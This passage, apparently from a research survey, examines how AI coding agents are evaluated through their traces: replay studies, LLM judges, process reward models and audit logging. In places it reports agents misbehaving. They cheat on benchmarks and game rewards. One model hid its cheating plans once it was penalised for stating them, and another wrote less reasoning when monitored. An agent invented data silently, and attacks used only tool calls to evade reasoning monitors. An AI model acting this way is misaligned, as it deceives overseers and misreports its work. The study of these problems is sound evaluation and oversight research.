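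The agent's tests were somewhat informative, since when both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But someone who saw only the agent's final report would greatly overestimate the improvement. The trace would show that the agent had written the tests itself, how few there were, and whether its first attempt had already passed them all, as it did in 26 of the 132 builds.

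### One model with three time horizons

Even when evaluators know which runs involved cheating, they have to decide how to count them, and this choice can greatly change the score. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

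Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have been able to complete honestly. Counting it as a success gives full credit for work the model may not have done. Leaving it out avoids both errors, but the remaining tasks may be unrepresentative, especially if the model cheats more often on hard ones. A trace can help evaluators identify these runs, but it can't show how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

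## Do process scores measure what they claim to measure?

If an LLM judge reads a failed run and picks out step 12 as the mistake, a developer will probably assume that a better step 12 would have saved the run. The trace alone can't confirm this, because it records only what followed the action the agent took.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, separate three questions that evaluators often treat as one:

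- What will the agent do next?
- How uncertain is the result on this task?
- Did one particular step change the result?

They studied all three with a deliberately narrow task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, read an issue and searched the project for the files that needed changing, without editing anything. They collected 499 episodes from 12 repositories, all based on SWE-bench Verified. In 94% of the episodes, the agent named every file that the human fix had changed.

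The agent's next action was partly predictable. When it turned to something it hadn't visited before, a predictor that used only the latest tool output had the right target among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor based on dependencies between the project's files. The agent mostly follows up on what it has just seen. This helps predict its behaviour, but an agent can be just as predictable when it is searching the wrong folder.

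To measure uncertainty, the researchers restarted runs several times from the same point and recorded how much the results varied. The agent's task accounted for 64% of the differences in this variation, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The step's position and the type of tool explained almost none. If results on a task vary widely, running the agent several times may help, but the variation doesn't identify a faulty step.

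### The effect of one action

He and colleagues define the effect of replacing one action with another as

θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | history before step t]

Here, a is the action the agent took at step t, a′ is an alternative, and Y is the result, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. E is the average over the ways the run could continue. The history before step t is the same for both actions.

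In an invented example, an agent is looking for the file behind a date error. After five steps, it searches the `ui` folder. If someone restarts the agent from that point 100 times with the same search, it finds the file in 50 runs. If it searches the `dates` folder instead, it finds the file in 75. The effect of the replacement is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, so searching `ui` lowered the agent's chance of success by 25 percentage points compared with searching `dates`, even if it found the file in the recorded run.

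Running the whole task again with a ban on searching `ui` would answer a different question, because the first five steps could also change.

The amount of text a step produces is a poor guide to its effect. He et al. point out that a search with no results adds almost nothing to the record, yet it may lead the agent to leave the right folder. Reading a long file may add pages to the log without changing what the agent does.

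### What replay needs

Researchers can use replay to estimate the effect of choosing one action over another. They restore a run to a chosen point, let the agent continue several times after each action, and average the results for each. The difference between the two averages is the estimate.

The record has to include everything that influenced the agent's choice. Some scaffolds shorten a long history to save space, and if the log doesn't include exactly what was left in the agent's context, nobody can recreate the situation in which it chose. None of the runs in this study shortened their history.

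The environment also has to return the same output for the same command. The researchers reran 100 actions three times each, and the outputs matched exactly.

The agent's choices also need to vary. If it sometimes searches `ui` and sometimes `dates` from the same point, ordinary replays show how both turn out. But in a small check, the agent always made the same choice at five of ten points. At such points, He and colleagues insert a different action, run it for real and let the agent continue from the actual output. Made-up output would instead test how the agent reacts to false information. The inserted action may still be one the agent would hardly ever choose, in which case the estimate describes a slightly different agent.

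### Effects too weak to locate

Because the agent nearly always succeeded, He and colleagues measured the share of the necessary files it found instead of whether it passed or failed. They estimated effects at 190 points in runs on 38 tasks, with eight continuations from each point. Altogether they ran 1,901 continuations, which took 12.7 hours.

Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. At about half the points, all the continuations gave the same result.

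Eight continuations are enough to detect only large effects. In the `ui` example, eight replays of each search might give four successes for one and six for the other. If the two searches were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than 40% of the time. To detect a real difference of 25 percentage points 80% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 60 replays of each action, and these runs had about 20 steps each.

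He and colleagues therefore present the result as a limit on what they could measure at a feasible cost, and don't claim that single steps never matter. They doubt that more replays would help much, since the uncertainty seems to come from the task itself. This argument is less convincing, because how much results vary after a step differs from how far the step shifts their average. A task could be uncertain throughout and still have one step that matters.

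File-finding tasks also leave much untested. An agent that only reads files can usually recover from a mistake by searching somewhere else, but recovery may be much harder after an agent deletes data or builds ten edits on a mistaken first one. With a 94% success rate, there were also few failures to explain.

### Failures that one action can repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, found much larger effects in a simulated back office, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step and supplies one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and applies the replacement, and the original agent continues on its own five times. Five more continuations with the original action serve as a placebo:

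repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Agents that restarted from a random step with no change succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, the diagnosing model would get credit for those recoveries. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. No difference between any two models remained significant after correction for the 78 comparisons.

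In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but did not meet the requirement for an email to the customer. Nine models each replaced the email. With each replacement, the agent succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, one step before the email. All five continuations after that change failed, while three out of five succeeded with the original refund.

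The way Canale and Soulis chose their failures helps explain the large effects. Of 792 first attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure, and they kept only the 62 where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted. The diagnosing models also knew that the run had failed and could choose where to intervene, whereas He and colleagues tested evenly spaced points. Both results can be true, since some failures depend heavily on one action, but a study that selects for repeatable failures can't show how common that dependence is.

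Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for steps that made success impossible. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they checked after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made this impossible. The share was 7.6% for 198 failures on SWE-bench Verified, but 87.4% for a set of telecom tasks.

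In most of the other τ-bench failures, the agent gave up while success was still possible. An evaluator who insists on naming the step that ruined such a run will name one even if no step did. The test is strict, though, because it doesn't count steps that make success very unlikely but not impossible.

Repairing a run doesn't show what originally caused it to fail. Canale and Soulis credit any action that rescues the run, and a late correction may rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. Conversely, if a run contains two mistakes and either would be enough to make it fail, the run still fails when only one is corrected. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such cases with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of steps. Its checks used artificial data with known causes, so the method may work less well on real runs.

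### Why judges blame late steps

Replays use a lot of resources, so many evaluators ask an LLM judge to read the finished trace instead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises systems that define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the result, and then have a judge reason about the correction instead of running it.

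A judge that reads the whole trace scores each step with hindsight. Suppose an agent makes a sensible search at step 4, misreads the output at step 9 and submits the wrong file at step 18. The judge may blame step 18 because the mistake is most visible there, although the misreading at step 9 had already made a wrong submission inevitable. Hindsight can also make the search look foolish, although it was a good choice given what the agent knew. Later steps are partly consequences of earlier ones, so they aren't neutral evidence about whether an earlier choice was good.

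He and colleagues tested this on 70 runs, keeping the judge and its instructions the same. When the judge saw only the first 60% of a run and not its result, the step it picked was on average 21% of the way through. When it saw the whole run and its result, the average was 75%. It picked a later step in 59 runs and the same step in 10. In a test on 23 runs, two other judges also picked later steps when they saw more.

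Some of this shift was inevitable, because a judge that sees only the first 60% of a run can't pick a step from the last 40%. The researchers' earlier design had a worse version of this problem, because it cut each run just before the step that the replays pointed to. Fixing the cut at 60% reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A fairer test would let both judges choose only from the early steps and show one of them what happened afterwards. Withholding the result separately would show whether the shift came from seeing the later steps or from knowing whether the run succeeded. Only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, so the judge was often assigning blame where little had gone wrong.

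When the judge had the full trace, 90% of the steps it chose had opened or revealed a file that the human fix changed, compared with 41% of all steps. This would help a reviewer find the important moments in a long log, but a step can be relevant to the answer without having changed the result.

Judges sometimes place the cause of a failure early in the run, as GPT-4o tended to do in Naagarajan and Streif's tests, where such answers were scored as wrong against the benchmark's labels. When no step had made success impossible, the benchmark labeled the point where the agent gave up as the cause, and this was usually the end of the run. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, therefore matched the label 67–96% of the time on three sets of runs. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose cause could be confirmed by replay.

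When the researchers explained the labelling convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Much of its earlier error had come from interpreting "decisive" differently. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by defining a critical error in the judge's instructions as one whose correction would have led towards success. The instructions also warn against choosing a later step merely because the failure shows up there. The judge still sees the whole trajectory, so hindsight may still affect its choice.

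Agreement between judges doesn't show that process scores measure what they claim to, either. In Canale and Soulis's study, GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of choosing the step the other models favoured, but it ranked eighth at repairing runs. The differences in repair could be due to chance, but the ranking at least shows that the two measures aren't interchangeable.

### Process reward models

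A process reward model is trained to score individual steps. Work on maths problems by DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 made the idea prominent. People marked the steps of a solution as right or wrong, and a model learned to predict their marks. Maths suits this method because a mistake in algebra is a mistake whatever comes next, but a step in a development trace, such as searching for a file, isn't right or wrong in the same way.

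Step scores have since spread to web browsing, software engineering and data analysis (*Rewarding the Scientific Process*, 2026). In *SWE-Shepherd*, for example, Khan (2026) scores each action in SWE-bench trajectories by its estimated contribution to the fix, then trains a small model to predict those scores.

Labelling steps by hand is precise but expensive, so some methods restart a run repeatedly after each step and record how often it succeeds. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), restarting is impractical for long coding tasks because every label needs many complete continuations. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) starts from the human fix, infers which files and behaviour a developer would have had to discover, and scores steps by progress towards them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores steps against a rubric.

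*SWE-MILE* (2026) measures progress from the files the agent has seen and the state of the tests. In simplified form:

progress = w₁ × relevant files seen + w₂ × failing tests fixed

reward for a step = progress after − progress before

Both quantities are shares between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for relevant files seen and 0.6 for failing tests fixed. If the agent has seen all the relevant files but fixed none of four failing tests, its progress is 0.4. An edit that fixes two of the tests raises its progress to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the edit earns 0.3.

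A score for the agent's current position is easily mistaken for a score for its last step. If an agent has a 95% chance of success both before and after opening a file, a model that predicts success will give that step 0.95, even though the step had no effect on the chance of success. A high score may only mean that the task is easy, so an evaluator who wants to credit single steps has to look at the change in the score.

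He and colleagues also argue that process reward models use information from the future, because their labels come from completed runs. This is a fair objection to methods that label every step with the final result of its run, since a good search could get a bad label because of a careless edit ten steps later. It applies less to averages over fresh continuations, which He and colleagues use for their own estimates. They didn't test their criticism on a process reward model.

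There is firmer evidence that these models depend on the agents they learned from. *Before the Rollout Ends* reports that learned scorers can be sensitive to a change of agent or scaffold. A developer who switches agents would therefore need to recheck the scorer, because a fall in scores could just mean that the new agent works differently.

### Written reasoning and recorded actions

Some process scores rely on what an agent writes about its own work, so they are unreliable if that account is inaccurate. TQS, for example, depends partly on the intentions an agent announces.

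A model's written reasoning is often an incomplete account of how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave reasoning models hints to the answers of test questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. Newer models may also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less.

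Some successful attacks in those simulations contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to examine, even though the record of actions contained the attack.

Recorded actions are better evidence of what an agent did than its own account, because the scaffold logs them as they run. If an agent reports that it tested a patch but the log contains no test, the report is wrong. But a logged command doesn't show why the agent ran it, so the agent's written reasoning can still help.

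Written reasoning is most useful when it contains an admission, such as GPT-5.2's mention of the `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI likewise considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### When training rewards the score

A process score that works on existing runs may stop working once agents are trained to raise it. For example, an agent rewarded for a high score on AgentLens's coherence formula might learn not to go back and read the code after a failed test, which would raise its score but make its debugging worse.

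Oderinwale shows how easily a developer can turn sequences of actions into rewards. One scheme gives points for running tests between edits. Another rewards going straight from an edit to submission and penalises tests. An agent trained with the first scheme could collect points by running a test that can't fail, and the record would then show the approved pattern even though the agent hadn't really checked its code.

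Rewards based on results are harder to fake than rewards based on commands. Under SWE-MILE's method, an agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gains nothing, because the loss and the gain cancel out. The file component of the reward looks easier to exploit. It keeps the highest value the agent has reached, so opening more files can't lower it, and an agent might learn to open every file unless something else discourages this.

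*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train agents, gives the same general warning about process reward models. Li and colleagues' experiment with TQS doesn't remove the concern, because the new model only imitated runs selected using the score. It couldn't try different behaviours and learn which ones scored well.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also teach it to hide misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave out the plan but often still cheated.

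The main argument for keeping written reasoning away from the graders that set rewards is that a model graded only on its actions and results gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. The reasoning can still change as a side effect of other training, so a developer has to keep checking whether it remains informative. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it measures this during training and before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

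### Scores that don't need a causal claim

A process score can be useful without proving what caused a result. For example, the GPT-4.1 agent took 57 steps after its tests had passed, and those steps used compute whether or not they affected the patch. Likewise, Badertdinov and Golubev's profiles are useful for comparing workflows, even though they don't show which one works better.

A score can also be worth using if it helps with a particular decision. TQS helped to choose better training runs, although nobody has shown which of its measures caused the improvement. He et al. accept such uses but object to treating a useful signal as proof that a particular step mattered.

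A process score's predictions should be compared with those of a simple measure such as run length. In Naagarajan and Streif's main set of τ-bench runs, the number of steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. A complicated process score that does no better may only be measuring length. Failed runs had longer transcripts on airline tasks but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks, so the direction of the relationship between length and failure can also change between tasks.

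The defence no longer holds once someone uses a description to change the agent. Shu and colleagues found more long searches in failed runs. A developer who blocks long searches because of this finding is assuming that the searches cause the failures, and would need to test that first.

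## Do standards made for learners fit systems that optimise a score?

A long search through a project may waste an agent's time, but the same search can teach a student how the project fits together. Students write programs mainly to learn, and often nobody uses the programs after the lesson. People run a coding agent to get a result, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed during the run. What the agent reads and tries can help it later in the same run, but unless the scaffold saves notes, the next run starts without it.

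Psychologists separate learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a lasting change in what someone knows or can do, which they can also use in new situations. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it.

Performance during practice and lasting learning can move in opposite directions. In one experiment in their review, students practised finding the volumes of four kinds of object. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during the session, so a teacher who graded the session would have preferred that method. But those who practised the four kinds in mixed order did better a week later.

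An agent with fixed weights has only performance in this sense. Developers can train a new model on its runs, but they can then test that model directly.

### What student traces show about students

Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, tested how much traces add to finished programs as a source of information about students. Their data come from Pencil Code, a free website where students program drawings, music and stories. From 2015 to 2024 the site kept the versions of each program that a student ran. The researchers trained small language models on three kinds of data:

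- the real traces
- only the final program from each trace
- artificial traces, which build up the final program by adding lines

Each model also learned a numerical representation of each student. For students and assignments that had appeared in its training data separately but not together, the model trained on real traces wrote final programs about as close to the students' own as the final-program model did, and its programs were more varied. Its representations also gave better predictions of a student's average habits, even for some features that appear in finished code.

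One of these habits is backtracking, which the researchers measure as the share of edits that satisfy

d(P_after, P_final) > d(P_before, P_final)

Here P is the student's program and d is the edit distance, so a backtracking edit takes the program further from its final version. CTSiM measured distance from an expert's model, but this measure uses the student's own final program, so it doesn't penalise an unusual design. However, it treats the last saved program as the student's goal, even if the student gave up.

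The researchers also gave the models broken programs by students whose work wasn't in the training data. The model trained on real traces produced a program that ran without errors 60–64% of the time, compared with 39–45% for the model trained on artificial traces. Adding line deletions to the artificial traces helped little, with a rate of 40–41%. Real mistakes and repairs evidently contain information that these artificial edits lack, though a program that runs may still not do what the student wanted.

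In another test, Ross and colleagues replaced the student's representation with that of a "strong" student, who had saved many programs and rarely backtracked. More of the repaired programs ran, but they were less like the ones the students had written. A user who only wants working code would accept that trade, but a teacher might not, because the student has to understand the repair and continue from it.

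### Four behaviours in learners and agents

| Behaviour | In a learner | In an agent | Should the grade carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Can build knowledge that shows only later | Has to help within the run | Only for exploration relevant to the task |
| Repeated failure | Can accompany practice that teaches more | Useful if it changes the next attempt | No; penalise retries that change nothing |
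| Efficiency | Weak evidence of learning | Saves the user time and money | No; it should count for more in an agent |
| Asking for help | Can show awareness of a gap, or avoidance of the work | Can supply a requirement that only the user knows | Partly; judge whether the question was necessary |

### Exploration

In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and another only from day 11. Until then, the second group made about as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, the second group's errors quickly fell to about the level of the first group. They had therefore learned the maze during the first ten days, though their error scores didn't show it.

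An agent's exploration has to be useful before the run ends. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark set in a game engine, credits an agent for inspecting something the reference solution depends on only if the agent inspects it before first changing it. On 11 tasks whose solutions depend on other scripts, runs that read all of those scripts before editing had a pass rate 17.8 percentage points higher than runs that read none. The size of the gap is very uncertain (95% interval 2.3 to 33.3 points), but differences between models or tasks can't explain it, because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same task.

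There is less reason to reward breadth. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that agents in three scaffolds inspected 8–12 times as many files as necessary. Oderinwale found that each model usually has a point beyond which opening more files becomes a sign of struggle. An agent can't identify in advance which files it will need, so some excess is unavoidable. But a rubric like PISA's, which gives extra points for running every experiment, would reward an agent for searching after it had found enough.

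### Repeated failure

People can learn more from practice in which they make more mistakes. Soderstrom and Bjork describe trainees who diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on more varied problems made more errors during practice but solved more new problems later. Since the errors were a side effect of the variety that helped them, a teacher has no reason to reward errors themselves, but deducting marks for them could push students towards easier practice.

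An agent's failed attempt is useful if it changes what the agent does next. The user study in *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugging tool for agents, includes a run in which an agent kept making the same change to a file until the run ended. Repeating a failed edit gives the agent no new information unless something else has changed. The same is true for a student, but a teacher has a reason to find out what the student misunderstood, while an agent's user may just want to stop the run.

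Runs with similar numbers of steps can differ in how many of their attempts are useful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two models in the same scaffold on a one-line fix to Django. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task in 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and checked the result several times. GPT-4 took 36 actions and failed, causing 28 syntax errors and never running the project's tests.

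Mehtiyev and Assunção label each action together with its result. A clean edit is P, an edit that causes a syntax error is Ps, a passing test is Vp, and a failing test is Vf. With these labels, a failed test followed by a new repair looks different from a series of broken edits.

### Efficiency

Practice that looks wasteful can help a learner. In a 1929 experiment, Krueger had one group stop studying a list of words once they could recall all of them, while a second group kept studying until they had done twice as many trials. The second group remembered more words on tests up to 28 days later. An agent with fixed weights can't benefit from extra practice in this way.

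For an agent's user, extra steps are mainly a drawback, but the length of a run is a poor guide to its quality. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, partly because hard tasks take longer and cause more failures. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer.

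Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more effort on validation succeeded more often. This may reflect differences between models, because a stronger model could both test more and write better code.

Current agents divide their work in different ways. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several projects, found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to start editing early and make large, concentrated changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explored for longer, then alternated small edits with tests. Longer runs did not consistently produce better results. This comparison gives no reason to prefer agents that make small edits and test each one, though a teacher might prefer that workflow for a beginner.

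### Asking for help

A student's question may show that they have noticed a gap in their understanding, or that they want someone else to do the work. Teachers often want students to try a problem before asking. An agent gains no lasting benefit from struggling with a problem, so it should usually ask early if a request leaves out something only the user knows.

Models differ greatly in whether they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, on office tasks that lacked some information, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work based on a guess.

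Simply counting questions would reward agents for interrupting people. *ClarEval* (2026) penalises redundant questions because one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *CONTRA* (2026) measures

precision = questions that identify a new missing requirement / all questions asked

*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores clarification separately from the finished software, so good questions can't compensate for bad code. Its tests include 80 tasks with nothing missing, where any question lowers the clarification score. For example, an agent that asks six useful questions on vague tasks and four needless ones on complete tasks has a precision of 0.6.

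An evaluator also has to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user, answered or not, and excludes doubts in the agent's private reasoning. A teacher might give a student credit for noticing a gap, but an agent that notices one and silently guesses has not helped its user.

### Running the same builder again

A developer can run an agent with fixed weights on the same task thousands of times, changing one thing, and each run is still a first attempt. Students can't repeat a first attempt because they learn something from it.

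*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) uses repeated attempts to measure consistency and how much the attempts differ in the files read and patches produced. Suppose two agents each make four attempts at each of ten tasks. One solves five tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the other solves each task on two of the four attempts. Both have a 50% solve rate. The first is more predictable, but the second may be more useful to someone who can test several patches and keep the one that works.

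One of the main reasons to grade a student's process is that a teacher who sees only one attempt may need the log to judge whether the student could succeed again. This reason is weaker for an agent because its developer can run it again and measure how often it succeeds, at least on tasks that cost little to repeat and do no harm when the agent fails.

### People and agents on the same office tasks

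*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that human and agent workflows can look similar even when their results are very different. The study compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people did each task, using whatever tools they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the OpenHands scaffold with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

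The researchers recorded the people's mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots. Software split each recording where the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related pieces into steps and labelled each step with its goal. The researchers processed the agents' runs the same way, then matched the agents' steps with the people's.

Human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. People and agents differed much more in how they carried out those steps. People used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design work. At a finer level of detail, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also used code, but only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who didn't.

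The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the humans'. On tasks where both succeeded, agents took 88.3% less time. They also took up to 96.6% fewer actions, which the paper describes as being faster, but one agent action can enter a whole file. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two OpenHands agents. Those costs don't include the time someone would need to check the agents' work.

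In one task, an agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers without saying so. The run could easily have passed a rubric that checked for the expected steps. Wang and colleagues found that the automatic labels often just restated the user's instruction, such as extracting data from the receipts, when the agent had invented the entries. A familiar sequence of steps is therefore weak evidence of good work, and an evaluator has to check what happened within each step.

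These agents date from 2025, so their success rates and prices are a poor guide to current systems. The problem with the labels could affect any evaluation that compares workflows only at a high level.

### When a student works with an AI

A good program that a student built with an AI may not show that the student learned anything. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) uses programs and chat histories collected from an introductory Python class of 163 students. The students had one 50-minute session to finish a partly written number-guessing game and could use ChatGPT or another language model.

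Of the 146 students with valid submissions, 135 asked for a complete solution at least once, and 119 handed in the AI's code unchanged. Only four asked the AI to explain its code. The researchers sorted the conversations into eight patterns:

| Pattern | Students |
|---|---|
| Asks once for a full solution and submits it | 52 |
| Keeps asking for a full solution | 37 |
| Gets a full solution, then refines it through further prompts | 35 |
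| Uses the AI briefly but writes different code | 10 |
| Alternates between new code and fixes without settling on a solution | 8 |
| Gets a full solution, then changes it substantially | 7 |
| Asks for one feature at a time | 5 |
| Mainly asks for help with debugging | 3 |

These counts add up to 157, so either some students appear twice or the table has an error. The paper also says that the students wrote 662 prompts, but its table of conversation lengths totals 339. The number of labels assigned to prompts is also 662, and many prompts had more than one label.

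Students who submitted the AI's first solution had a median score of 113 out of 130, while those who wrote their own code had a median of 103. Final course grades did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study included no later test without AI, so it can't show which group learned more from the exercise. The first group's higher score isn't evidence that it learned more.

The chat history is more informative than the program because it shows who delegated the work. But a student who sent one prompt may have studied the answer carefully before submitting it, and the chat history wouldn't show that.

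A student's prior knowledge also affects how they use the AI. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students through a graduate data-science course and analysed more than 7,000 logged events. Technical experience predicted success when students had enough time, while familiarity with AI did not. More experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the AI to improve their plans. Novices mostly used it for immediate problems, such as error messages.

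An evaluator of joint work must therefore judge the program and the person separately. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes that people must be able to use and check the product without the original AI, and that the student must still be able to explain the work or apply the same ideas elsewhere. The proposal includes worked examples and still needs testing, but its requirements call for the right evidence. A teacher could, for example, have the student change one rule of the guessing game without AI and explain the change.

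Researchers can apply a similar method to professionals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines developers' prompts, recordings of what they did and their later explanations, and uses separate rubrics to assess how well they understood the process and the solution.

In professional work, evaluators also need to judge the agent separately from the final code, because people correct what it writes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. Grading the agent on those commits would credit it with the developers' corrections.

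### Is good practice the same for every builder?

One position is that good practice doesn't depend on who is building. An edit can break code whether a person or an agent made it, so both should test their changes. Inventing data is wrong in either case. Mehtiyev and Assunção's results fit this view, since the agents that read first and validated more also succeeded more often. People who have to maintain an agent's code also benefit from a record of an orderly process.

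The opposing position is that a machine's process matters only where it predicts reliability, safety or cost. Some good habits compensate for human limits. For example, Wang and colleagues saw people reread their instructions during long tasks, and suggest limited memory as one possible reason. An agent that still has the full instructions in its context may not need to reread them.

Both positions support testing and relevant reading. They differ on an agent that reliably produces good work at low cost but skips a step that people consider good practice, such as writing a plan. A teacher can reasonably insist on the plan because the student will need that skill later. An agent's developer can run it with and without a plan to see whether planning helps, so the second position seems more convincing.

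Judging a system by its behaviour requires evidence that the behaviour predicts something. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns that links between behaviour and success can guide an investigation but don't predict individual outcomes. If 80% of successful runs included a test, the chance of success after a test could still be low, because most failed runs may have included one too. Badertdinov and Golubev recommend reporting behaviour alongside task success, which avoids treating a habit as a substitute for results.

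Safety is the hardest case for a standard based only on prediction, because serious accidents may be too rare to measure. A developer shouldn't wait for data on lost databases before requiring an agent to make a backup.

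## What must be recorded for a trace to serve as audit evidence?

The people who build a model or program usually also keep the trace, and they may prefer to leave some things out. An agent that can write to its own log can also omit things. Before relying on a trace, an auditor has to check that it contains enough to answer the question and has not been altered.

### What the auditor needs

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
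|---|---|
| Exact versions of the code and data | A rerun may use files that someone has since changed |
| Every prompt, including text the scaffold added or removed | Nobody can tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or never received it |
| Full tool outputs | The claim that the tests passed rests on the agent's word |
| Versions and settings of the model and scaffold | A rerun may use a different agent with the same name |
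| The agent's permissions at each step | Nobody can tell whether an action was allowed |
| All runs, including abandoned ones | The best of 200 attempts looks like the only one |
| A log the agent cannot edit | The agent can remove or invent evidence |

Summaries are a poor substitute for these records, as the lost trajectories of Bao and colleagues' DeepSeek V3 runs showed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one practical format, from a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in system designs. Each run has a file that lists the tool's version, the model and the model's settings. A separate log has one line for each call to the model, with the time and the number of tokens. A rerun may still not produce the same text, because model providers don't promise identical outputs even for identical settings. An auditor therefore also needs a record of what the model returned.

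Many logging tools record too little for an audit. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that tools commonly record the inputs, outputs and timing of single calls. Fewer record the agent's stated reasons, its permissions or the links between agents. For example, a log might show that one agent sent a message and another deleted a file, but not that the second agent was acting on the first one's request.

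What a trace records also depends on where the logging software runs. Software inside the agent's framework records which agent made a call and for which task, but it can miss activity outside the framework. Software that monitors the network or operating system records that activity, but often can't link it to the agent that caused it. Wang and colleagues found few tools that combine the two approaches.

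Later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the log left out. Some software reconstructs an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help a developer find a bug, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a record of what the agent wrote at the time.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash is the kind of fingerprint that Atinafu and Cohen used to detect edits to a scoring script. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

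hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function.

In an invented example, a developer trains three models, which score 71%, 64% and 79%. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fingerprint is the last two digits of 7 × the previous fingerprint + the new score, starting from zero. The fingerprint after the second run is 61, the last two digits of 7 × 71 + 64 = 561.

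| Log | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores: 71, 64, 79 | 71 | 61 | 06 |
| Someone changes the second score to 77 | 71 | 74 | 97 |
| Someone deletes the second run | 71 | | 76 |

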